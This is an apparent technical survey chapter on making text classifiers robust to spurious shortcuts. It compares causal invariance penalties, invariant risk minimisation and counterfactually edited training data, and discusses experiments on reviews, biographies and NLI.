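Even where the theorem applies, invariance can discard information that is useful everywhere. In one of Veitch and colleagues' counterexamples, put in terms of films, reviewers mention Adam Sandler exactly when a film is both good and a comedy. Genre affects whether his name appears, so an invariant predictor must ignore the name, even though reviews that mention him are positive in every possible corpus. If the four combinations of genre and quality are equally common and the reviews contain nothing else useful, using the name raises accuracy from 50% to 75%. If the association is purely spurious and every genre has both good and bad films, the best invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case loss of all predictors.

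The penalty can also remove too much. Suppose book buyers write more cheerful and more detailed reviews than other buyers. Cheerfulness doesn't cause the detail, so an invariant predictor of helpfulness can use detail. But the marginal penalty discourages this because detail is associated with sentiment. Veitch and colleagues call this the main limitation of their graphs.

### The 2021 experiments

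Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with each penalty at a range of weights. Their first test used Amazon reviews of clothing, where the rating is the label and the graph is anti-causal. For each review they tossed a coin and attached one of two meaningless endings to common words such as "the". They selected reviews so that the coin agreed with the rating 30% of the time, then swapped the endings in the test reviews. The conditional penalty, which matches the graph, cut the share of predictions changed by the swap to 1.4%. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties greatly reduced accuracy. One would expect this, because a perfect classifier would predict "positive" for 30% of reviews with one ending and 70% with the other, and the marginal penalty penalizes that difference.

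A more natural test used the review's sentiment as Z, with the star rating as a proxy. The causal task was to predict whether a review received many helpful votes, and the anti-causal task was to predict whether the product had a "Clothing" tag. The test replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the task's causal structure made predictions less sensitive to this change. The marginal penalty made them more sensitive in the anti-causal task.

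The matching penalties also improved accuracy when the link between sentiment and label changed, but slightly reduced it when the link stayed the same. Without a penalty, the helpfulness classifier did worse than chance once the link strongly reversed. The texts in these tasks are real, but Veitch and colleagues created the associations by selecting reviews for one task and setting different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews in the other.

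Their last test used MNLI, with Z recording whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. They measured worst-group accuracy over the six combinations of label and negation. The conditional penalty improved it greatly with little loss of overall accuracy, and the marginal penalty did not improve it.

A model that was invariant to negation would be bad at inference, so this result is good for another reason. A perfect classifier changes its prediction when someone adds "not". Its conditional penalty is still zero, because it predicts "contradiction" for every contradiction, with or without a negation. Its marginal penalty is large because negated hypotheses are contradictions more often than other hypotheses are. For a word that the task requires, the conditional penalty therefore mainly discourages error rates that differ between examples with and without the word. The penalty does not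 require true invariance, which is useful here because the model can still respond to the word.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied the same penalties to reward models. To penalize dependence on length, they divided answers into bins by length and added up the MMD between the rewards in every pair of bins. In another variant, they applied the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. They report that the method reduced biases towards long answers and towards agreeing with the user. The marginal version carries the risk described above for detail in reviews. If thorough answers are both longer and better, the penalty also discourages the model from rewarding thoroughness.

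### Invariant risk minimisation

The penalties require a record of Z for every training text. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed a method that needs only texts from several environments, such as different websites or years. The idea is that an association that holds equally in all of them will probably hold elsewhere. Their example is a classifier of animal photographs. If 80% of the cows in one country stand on green pasture and 90% in another, the difference is evidence that the pasture isn't part of what makes something a cow.

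Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a representation Φ of the input, and a classifier w on top of it, to minimise the total loss over the environments, with the constraint that w must be an optimal classifier on top of Φ in each environment separately. With the usual losses, this constraint means that the expected label given Φ(X) must be the same in every environment.

Checking the constraint exactly would require solving a separate training problem for each environment at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ output the prediction itself and minimises

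Σ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w × Φ) at w = 1)²], summed over the environments e.

Rᵉ is the loss in environment e, and w is now a number that multiplies all the predictions. If the slope of Rᵉ with respect to w isn't zero, making every prediction more confident or less confident would lower the loss in that environment.

Suppose a shortcut word agrees with the label in 70% of the texts in the first environment and 90% in the second. A classifier that uses only this word gives the indicated label a probability s, with log-odds a = log(s/(1 − s)). If the word agrees with the label in a share p of the texts, the slope is a × (s − p). It is zero if the classifier ignores the word (a = 0) or if its confidence is right (s = p). Ordinary training gives s = 0.8, which is too confident in the first environment and not confident enough in the second. With λ = 100, the penalty at s = 0.8 is 3.84, while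 using the word lowers the total loss by only 0.39. The loss plus the penalty is lowest at s = 0.504, where the classifier almost ignores the word. But if the word agreed with the label 80% of the time in both environments, s = 0.8 would have no penalty and IRM would keep the shortcut.

Environments therefore have to differ in the strength of the shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues note that splitting a corpus at random doesn't help, because both halves have the same distribution, and that splitting it by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious associations. Shuffling data from different sources, a common practice, discards the information IRM needs.

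The best-known test in "Invariant Risk Minimization" (IRM) used pictures of handwritten digits in two colours. The label was whether the digit was below 5, with 25% of the labels flipped. The colour matched the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training reached 17.1% accuracy on the test and IRM reached 66.9%, while the best possible invariant model would reach 75%.

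*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a classifier can come extremely close to satisfying the IRM objective while relying on the shortcut for most test inputs. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of IRM can miss invariances that the full objective would capture, even in very simple problems, and can generalise worse than ordinary training. They also found IRM to be extremely fragile to sampling.

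Part of the difficulty is that, for a binary label, the penalty depends on a single number per environment, so too much confidence in one word can offset too little in another. Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee for linear models also requires far more environments than anyone uses. If a text is represented by 768 numbers and the model should keep half of them, the guarantee requires 386 environments. They call this result pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

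### Three shortcut mechanisms on three datasets

Grunenwald and colleagues asked whether IRM's success depends on where the shortcut comes from. They used three tasks: predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, which of four topics a news article belongs to, and whether a plot summary describes a thriller or a romance. They treated the first two as causal and the third as anti-causal.

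For each task they built three kinds of shortcut, with different strengths in the two training environments. Two are the planted tokens described earlier, one depending on the label and the other on a confounder. For the third, selection, they used features already in the data and changed only which texts they kept, so that, for instance, helpful reviews tended to be favourable and romances tended to have long descriptions. In the test data they reversed the shortcut completely. All the classifiers were linear layers on top of a fixed language model, DistilBERT.

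The table gives the accuracy after the reversal, first with ordinary training and then with IRM:

| Shortcut | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by the label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. When the shortcut stayed as it was in training, IRM did worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

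They then varied how much the training environments differed. With no difference, IRM did no better than ordinary training. Small differences often helped, and larger ones generally helped more. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a simplified linear model. A few very different environments can help more than many similar ones, and halving the difference can quadruple the number of examples needed. If the shortcut doesn't vary between environments, even unlimited data may not reveal which features are stable. They also construct cases in which the data are sufficient to identify the stable features but no fast algorithm can find them, provided that a related search problem is as hard as they assume.

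Grunenwald and colleagues' gains are smaller or less certain than they look. For the label-generated shortcut, they flipped 20% of the training labels, which made the text and the planted token about equally predictive of the label. The flipping matters a great deal on news articles, where ordinary training beat IRM by 81% to 73% after the reversal in separate runs with clean labels. On book reviews, IRM won even with clean labels, by 68% to 41%.

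They also chose the penalty weight by accuracy on the reversed data, which someone facing an unknown shift wouldn't have. Most weights between 50 and 125 gave similar results, so this choice probably didn't decide the outcome. In the table from that search, ordinary training beats IRM in every comparison for confounding, but they write in the accompanying text that IRM always won. The figures look like accuracies without a shift, so the rows may be mislabelled. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the results for confounding deserve less trust than the other six.

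### Gender in biographies and actors' names

Planted tokens have no meaning, so Grunenwald and colleagues added two tests with more realistic shortcuts. Bias in Bios is a corpus of about 400,000 short biographies in which profession and gender are associated. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one, such as physician and nurse. They then sampled the biographies so that the person had the typical gender for their profession in 99% of biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test data.

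IRM raised accuracy for all ten pairs of professions, and the average rose from 43.35% to 78.78%. The gain averaged 43.9 points for similar professions, where the rest of the text is less helpful, and 26.9 points for dissimilar ones. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

The association between gender and profession occurs naturally in the data, but Grunenwald and colleagues constructed the environments. To do so, they needed to know everyone's gender, which they could have used to balance gender against profession directly. They didn't compare IRM with balancing, so the experiment doesn't show that IRM makes better use of this information. They had also flipped 25% of the training labels to make gender competitive with the words about the job as a predictor of the label.

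The second test, ActorCorr, uses the film reviews with planted actors' names described earlier. Morgan Freeman's name goes with positive labels and Adam Sandler's with negative ones, more reliably in one environment than in the other. The gaps in the table show how many points of accuracy the model lost when a misleading name replaced the original one:

| Training | Overall test accuracy | Gap, negative reviews | Gap, positive reviews |
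|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 |

A weak penalty improved accuracy slightly but left most of the reliance on names, while a strong one reduced the reliance but also lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews. The average gap is lowest at λ = 100, at 4.9 points, partly because the model had begun to treat Sandler's name as a sign of a positive review. The resulting negative gap cancels part of the positive one, as Grunenwald and colleagues point out. The average absolute gap is 10 points at λ = 100 and about 6 at λ = 75.

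Part of the difficulty is probably that the names are rare. In the earlier calculation, every text contained the shortcut word. If only 5% of texts do, as in ActorCorr, and the rest add nothing to the slope, the word's benefit shrinks to a twentieth, but the penalty shrinks to a four-hundredth because the formula squares the slope. With λ = 100, the best compromise is then s = 0.76 instead of 0.504, so the classifier keeps most of its reliance on the word. A larger λ would fix this, but it would also increase the penalty on every other word whose meaning varies a little between environments.

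### Built environments and natural ones

Earlier results on language were much less encouraging. In 2021, Dranker, He and Belinkov, in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, tested IRM on natural language inference with a fully fine-tuned BERT. In a toy problem, IRM raised accuracy after a reversal from 0% to 100%. With tokens planted in SNLI, it raised it only from 79.2% to 83.5%. With shortcuts that were already in the data, the results were:

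| Pairs | Ordinary | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, wording of the hypothesis is misleading | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| SNLI, wording of the hypothesis is helpful | 97.4% | 91.4% |
| MNLI, word overlap is misleading (F1 score) | 62.7 | 64.1 |

The gains on misleading pairs are about as large as the variation between training runs. On HANS, IRM did worse than ordinary training. Some runs in the follow-up experiments ended up predicting at random. IRM did best when the shortcut was common and strong and the dataset was large.

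Grunenwald and colleagues report that this study found limited benefits with MNLI's genres as environments and better results with environments built to differ in a known bias. But the small gains in the table come from built environments. Dranker and colleagues trained a model on the hypothesis alone, or on measures of overlap, and used its predictions to build two environments. The shortcut gives the right label for 70% of the biased pairs in one and 90% in the other. Grunenwald and colleagues used the same strengths for two of their mechanisms, so a lack of variation between environments can't explain the small gains.

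Two other differences probably matter more. First, the sentences in SNLI predict the label well, so BERT relied less on the planted tokens to begin with and there was less for IRM to correct. Second, a fine-tuned model can fit its training data almost perfectly. When it gives every training example the correct label with high confidence, the slope in the IRM penalty is close to zero in each environment, even if the model uses the shortcut. A linear layer with 768 weights can't memorise 80,000 reviews with noisy labels, so its penalty doesn't vanish in this way. Grunenwald and colleagues froze the language model to get a clean comparison, and they acknowledge that the results may not carry over to fine-tuning, where I would expect smaller gains.

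Naturally occurring environments are harder still. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of such shifts, includes a task of predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews by reviewers who were not in the training data. IRM did not improve the average accuracy or the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Neither did CORAL, which makes the model's features similar across sources, or Group DRO, which minimises the loss in the worst group. One reason may be that some people's reviews give little indication of the rating they gave, which no method can fix. Reviewers also differ in how generous they are, so the same words can come with different ratings, and any particular shortcut may not vary between reviewers.

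### Does the graph matter, or the variation?

Veitch and colleagues conclude that the penalty that works depends on the causal graph. Grunenwald and colleagues conclude that a shortcut's origin matters less than whether its strength varies between environments. These findings are compatible because the two studies give the training method different information.

Veitch and colleagues have one corpus and a record of Z. Their penalties restrict how predictions may vary with Z. They can't tell from a single corpus how much of that variation is legitimate, so they have to rely on the causal graph.

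Grunenwald and colleagues trained on two environments with no record of Z. IRM compares what each prediction implies about the label across environments, and they used causal knowledge to build environments in which only the shortcut's relationship to the label changes. They kept the share of each label constant, and in the confounding experiments they varied how accurately the planted token reflected the confounder while keeping the confounder's effect on the label fixed. Under these conditions, all three mechanisms make the token predict the label better in one environment than in the other.

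Their analysis shows that the causal graph matters again when those conditions don't hold. If the confounder's effect on the label varies, IRM finds no stable relationship and fails. If the confounder only becomes more or less common, the best predictor from the text can change even though every mechanism stays the same. In an anti-causal task, a change in the share of each label has a similar effect.

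The film corpus from two sites shows what this means in practice. Suppose the labels are the reviewers' own ratings, so the task is anti-causal. Fans' ratings are 80% positive and critics' 20%. At both sites, "brilliant" appears in 40% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones:

| | Fans | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, among reviews with "Titanic" | 80% | 20% |
| Positive, among reviews with "brilliant" | 94% | 50% |
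| "Titanic", among positive reviews | 80% | 20% |
| "Brilliant", among positive reviews | 40% | 40% |

IRM with the two sites as environments depends on the first two rows. Both words relate to the label differently at the two sites, so the penalty discourages "brilliant" as well as "Titanic". The conditional penalty, with the site as Z, depends on comparisons like those in the last two rows, where only "Titanic" varies, so it keeps "brilliant", which a classifier needs.

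IRM would be more likely to work if annotators assigned the labels from the text alone. The share of positive labels among reviews containing "brilliant" might still differ between the two sites, but the same complete review would get the same label at both, so a model that uses the whole verdict would satisfy the constraint. In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits, the label proportions and digit shapes were the same in every environment. They note that a method that compares representations within each label could therefore have solved the task as well as IRM did.

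Anyone with several sources can make such a table before choosing a method. If words that plainly express the verdict vary as much as the suspected shortcut in the first kind of comparison, IRM will have trouble separating them. If those verdict words are stable within each label, the conditional penalty is the better choice. If neither comparison separates them from the shortcut, the sources differ in more than the shortcut, and no penalty can determine from these data which difference the classifier should ignore.

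## Training on edited texts

The training methods described so far can fail to distinguish a shortcut from the words that express a review's verdict. A human reader usually can, so researchers can have an editor change just enough of the review to reverse its verdict. They then train the classifier on both versions, which together are called counterfactually augmented data.

### Why edited pairs remove the association

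Here are two invented reviews with edited copies:

| Original | Edited copy |
|---|---|
| "I saw it the same week as Titanic. The acting is brilliant." (positive) | "I saw it the same week as Titanic. The acting is wooden." (negative) |
| "Another ocean romance after Titanic, and a dull one." (negative) | "Another ocean romance after Titanic, and a moving one." (positive) |

"Titanic" now occurs in two positive and two negative reviews. Any other word, or combination of words, that an editor leaves alone in every review would also occur equally often in both. In the film corpus from two sites, 340 of the 500 reviews with "Titanic" are positive. Edited copies of all 500 add 160 positive and 340 negative reviews, which brings the positive share to 50%. The share is also 50% within each site, so "Titanic" doesn't become a sign of a negative review among fans, whereas balancing the label against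 the word made it one. Editing works even if nobody has recorded the site or suspected a problem with the title.

The editor sets the verdict regardless of the site or the film, which deletes the arrows from them to the verdict in the causal graph. An experimenter would normally choose the verdict by tossing a coin, but giving every text both verdicts has the same effect without the chance variation.

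Suppose the verdict words give the two versions of a review log-odds of 2 and −2, and "Titanic" adds a weight w to both. The loss on the pair is

log(1 + e^−(2 + w)) + log(1 + e^−(2 − w)).

This is 0.254 at w = 0 and 0.362 at w = 1 or w = −1, so any nonzero weight on "Titanic" makes the classifier worse. But the cancellation depends on editors copying every review. If they copy only a random half, 56% of the reviews with "Titanic" are still positive.

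### Reviews and sentence pairs edited by hand

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowdworkers to edit 2,500 IMDB reviews so that the opposite label would fit, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Two workers edited each review, and the researchers read every result and rejected about 2%. They paid 65 cents per edit, and the study cost $10,778 in total, including its work on natural language inference.

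They then trained classifiers on original reviews, edited reviews or both. The table gives accuracy for a linear classifier and for BERT:

| Training reviews | Linear, original test | Linear, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
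| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

With training sets of equal size, using the combined data instead of only original reviews lowered each classifier's score on original reviews by less than two points and raised the two classifiers' scores on edited reviews by 33 and 9 points. The linear classifier trained on original reviews had associated "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. Editors had no reason to change either word, so neither word predicted the label in the combined data.

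The same group of editors edited both the training and test reviews, so part of the gain may come from learning how these people edit. BERT distinguished edited reviews from original ones with 77% accuracy. Results on text from other sources are better evidence. Compared with training on the same number of original reviews, training on the combined data raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

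For NLI, workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis of an SNLI pair to fit each of the other two labels, and three other people checked each edit. Editing the premise pairs the same hypothesis with all three labels, so a model can't predict the label from the hypothesis alone. A network given only hypotheses reached 60% accuracy on SNLI after training on 8,300 original pairs, but 44% after training on 8,300 original and edited pairs.

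### A causal account and a test of it

*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur et al., 2020) analyses a linear model in which a hidden cause influences two features, only one of which affects the label. For example, the verdict could be the feature that affects the label, and "Titanic" the one that doesn't. If the classifier measures the verdict perfectly, regression gives "Titanic" no weight. If it measures the verdict with noise, "Titanic" gets some weight because it contains information about the verdict. With all effects and variances equal to 1, including the variance of the noise, the weights are 0.6 for the verdict and 0.2 for "Titanic". Setting the verdict from outside breaks its link with "Titanic", so "Titanic" gets no weight however large the noise is.

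They argue that a network's imperfect representation of a text has much the same effect as noise. That would help explain why a classifier uses a title even when the other words determine the label.

They also offer an anti-causal version, in which the editor writes the review that the reviewer would have written if they had held the opposite opinion. This is less convincing, because someone who hated the film would probably have written a different review, not the same one with six words changed. Minimal edits are closer to an intervention on the words than on the opinion.

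If editors change the words that matter, replacing those words with random ones in the training data should lower accuracy most on new sources. For a linear classifier trained on IMDB reviews, this replacement lowered accuracy by about 11 points on IMDB and 29 on Yelp. Replacing the words that editors had left alone lowered accuracy by about 10 points on IMDB and raised it by 1.5 on Yelp, as Kaushik and colleagues had predicted. BERT's results fit the prediction less well. Its accuracy on Yelp fell by 31 points when the edited words were replaced, but it also fell by 14 when the other words were replaced, so the unedited text isn't just a source of shortcuts.

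### Replacing words with their antonyms

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, tried to do without editors:

1. Train a logistic regression and list the words with large weights.
2. Keep those that appear to cause the label, judging by whether a nearly identical context with a different word has the opposite label.
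3. Look up antonyms, and accept only those whose weight has the opposite sign.
4. In every text that contains a causal word, replace all such words with antonyms and reverse the label.
5. Train again on the original texts and the copies.

Replacing "boring" with "interesting" in "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" makes a positive sentence that still contains "free". Training with such edited copies shrinks the weight of "free" from −1.41 to −0.92. The weight doesn't reach zero, probably in part because texts without a causal word get no edited copy.

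The data were the 1,707 IMDB training reviews, about 8,200 single sentences from them, and 10,000 sentences from Kindle reviews. Each cell gives accuracy on the original test texts and then on texts that people had edited:

| Copies added to the training data | IMDB reviews | IMDB sentences | Kindle sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6%, 61.5% | 71.1%, 60.5% | 88.8%, 51.4% |
| Antonyms, causal words found automatically | 74.2%, 74.4% | 68.5%, 66.0% | 86.6%, 62.4% |
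| Antonyms, causal words chosen by people | 77.3%, 85.7% | 68.5%, 72.6% | 75.2%, 72.0% |
| Edits written by people | 81.8%, 86.9% | 70.5%, 76.2% | not tested |

The fully automatic version gains 12.9, 5.5 and 11.0 points on edited texts. To get the larger gains, people must pick out 264 to 285 causal words per corpus, which is still much less work than editing 1,700 reviews.

Wang and Culotta attribute the lower accuracy on original texts to the loss of shortcuts that still work there. That can't be the whole explanation, since human edits break the same associations without lowering accuracy on full IMDB reviews. Wrong labels on the automatically edited texts are a likely cause. The automatic step found only 32 causal words for IMDB, so replacing them leaves most of the sentiment in a long review unchanged. If "terrible" is on the list and "loved" isn't, the edit makes "The dialogue is terrible,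 but I loved every minute" more positive but labels it negative.

### What editors leave unchanged

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited NLI pairs, and separately on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. The two models did about equally well on MNLI. The edited data contained only 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data, because each edit repeats most of an existing sentence. If an edit takes as long as writing a new pair, there is no obvious reason to collect edits instead of new pairs.

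The edited data also made the model worse on a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that this happened because the share of contradictions among hypotheses with a negation was even higher in the edited data than in the original pairs. Editors apparently use "not" when they need a contradiction, just as the original SNLI writers did. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

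Their more general objection is that a feature nobody edits looks spurious, even if it affects the label. The corpus of 1,000 short reviews (630 "good", 70 "not good", 180 "bad" and 120 "not bad") shows how this happens. Suppose the editors reverse each review by changing the adjective, by adding or removing "not", or by writing one copy of each kind:

| Training data | Correct if judged by the adjective alone | Correct if "not" means negative and its absence positive |
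|---|---|---|
| Original | 81% | 70% |
| With adjective edits | 81% | 50% |
| With "not" edits | 50% | 70% |
| With both | 60% | 57% |

If the editors only add or remove "not", the adjective alone predicts the label no better than "Titanic" does. A classifier that combines "not" with the adjective labels all four rows correctly, but one that has trouble learning combinations will ignore the adjective.

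Joshi and He observed this in practice. They sorted the NLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time. Training on edits that only insert words gave 79.3% accuracy on other insertions, compared with 74.9% for training on ordinary SNLI data. But the model trained on insertions was less accurate than the one trained on SNLI data on edits that replace single words (67.8% compared with 75.2%) and on edits that change a negation (55.0% compared with 69.3%).

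Edited data can still help despite these results. Huang and colleagues found that adding the edits to the 1,700 pairs they came from improved accuracy on MNLI. Accuracy on MNLI also rose when Joshi and He used more types of edits while keeping the number of examples at 1,400. With fewer than about 2,000 examples, edited NLI data worked better than the same amount of ordinary data. A model that relies on shortcuts can still do well on MNLI, because negation is linked to contradiction there too. The poor results on negation are a stronger objection to edited data, because the edits should have weakened that shortcut.

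Another reply is to drop the requirement that edits be minimal. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) generates freer rewrites with the opposite sentiment. It reports that training on these rewrites gave higher accuracy than training on human edits for most sources outside the training data, although human edits remained better for tests that people had edited. In *CREST* (2023), adding valid synthetic edits equal to 4% of the IMDB training data improved accuracy on every outside source, but accuracy on those sources began to fall when the share reached 85%.

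### Language models as editors

Language models make edits cheap, so the main problem becomes knowing whether the new label is right. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, had 90 people label edits by five Qwen and Llama models. For film reviews, people found that only 42% to 73% of the edits had changed the label, depending on the model and the prompting method. Model judges were unreliable substitutes. Even the best differed from people by 22.8 points on average, and they generally accepted too many sentiment edits and too few NLI edits. (The paper defines the difference as the judge's rate minus people's, but the signs only make sense the other way round, since people accepted 100% of the NLI edits.)

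The most reliable judges came from a different model family than the editor and had not been fine-tuned on the dataset. Classifiers also performed better when trained on labels from judges that agreed more closely with people. Wang and colleagues conclude that the process still needs human oversight. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes than the ones they used, but the direct way to check is to compare the models' labels with a sample of human labels.

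*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* used newer models and stricter checks. GPT-5-mini edited only the premise, so that a phrase like "nobody is" would occur as often with a second label as with the first. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged each edit and had to agree, and some manual checks followed. In each round, a small model trained on about 14,600 edited pairs, their originals, and an equal number of other SNLI pairs, newly sampled each time to preserve its performance on the ordinary task.

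The share of test pairs for which the model got both versions right rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy on SNLI fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%. But the same process produced the training and test edits, and the editor was also one of the judges, so a test on human edits would be more convincing.

A more serious problem arises when the check is the classifier's own prediction. In Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, a language model keeps revising a text until a trained classifier changes its answer. If that classifier relies on "Titanic", deleting the title may be enough. The copy then has the same verdict as the original but the opposite label, and training on it strengthens the shortcut. The results after training were mixed:

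| Training data | IMDB | IMDB, edited by people | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 77.9% | 50.1% | 40.9% |
| With human edits | 92.7% | 91.3% | 58.4% |
| With model edits, range over six kinds of feedback | 87.9–93.1% | 71.1–90.9% | 37.5–44.1% |

The SNLI column is for edits to the hypothesis. The best model edits were about as good as human edits on IMDB but gave little or no benefit on SNLI, although Wang and colleagues describe the advantage of human edits there as marginal.

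A correct label isn't enough if the edit also changed something it wasn't meant to. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), which edits texts to test models rather than train them, has a useful procedure for catching such changes. Two judges compare the original and edited texts without knowing which is which or what the edit was meant to change, and both must accept the edit. Automatic checks also require that at most 35% of the words differ and that the length stays about the same.

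### Flipping the label or keeping it

The most direct edit for an irrelevant word is to replace "Titanic" with another title, or add it to a review that lacks it, and train on both versions with the same label. In the film corpus, adding the word to the 500 reviews without it and removing it from the other 500 also brings the share of positive reviews with "Titanic" to 50%. But someone has to identify the word first, and other words that fans favour remain as informative as before. Edits that flip the label address all the unedited words at once, including shortcuts nobody has noticed, but they require an editor who understands the review's verdict.

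Label-keeping edits can help even without retraining. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a version of each new text for every value of the shortcut, then average the classifier's predictions. If the classifier gives a review 95% with "Titanic" and 81% without it, the average is 88% whichever version it receives, compared with the 90% that the other words alone justify. Matton and colleagues prove that, if the shortcut and the relevant content are independent given the label, averaging with fixed weights ranks texts as well as the best predictor that ignores the shortcut, although the probabilities can be somewhat off. On two benchmarks with six language models, a method that chooses between equal weights and weights estimated from the model often performed almost as well as fine-tuning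 on balanced data.

Keeping the label after editing a necessary word can mislead the classifier. For example, deleting "not" from "not good" and keeping the negative label would teach it that "good" is negative. Joshi and He distinguish the two kinds of edits by the model errors they address. Edits that keep the label make the model less sensitive to changes that don't affect the label, and edits that flip the label make it more sensitive to changes that do.

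To learn how "not" affects the label, a classifier needs two kinds of label-flipping edits. Changing "not good" to "good" teaches it that the word matters, while changing "not good" to "not bad" teaches it that the word alone doesn't determine the label. In natural language inference (NLI), an edit of the second kind changes the premise and leaves "nobody is" in the hypothesis. Without guidance, editors tend to make the first kind, so the instructions should cover both.
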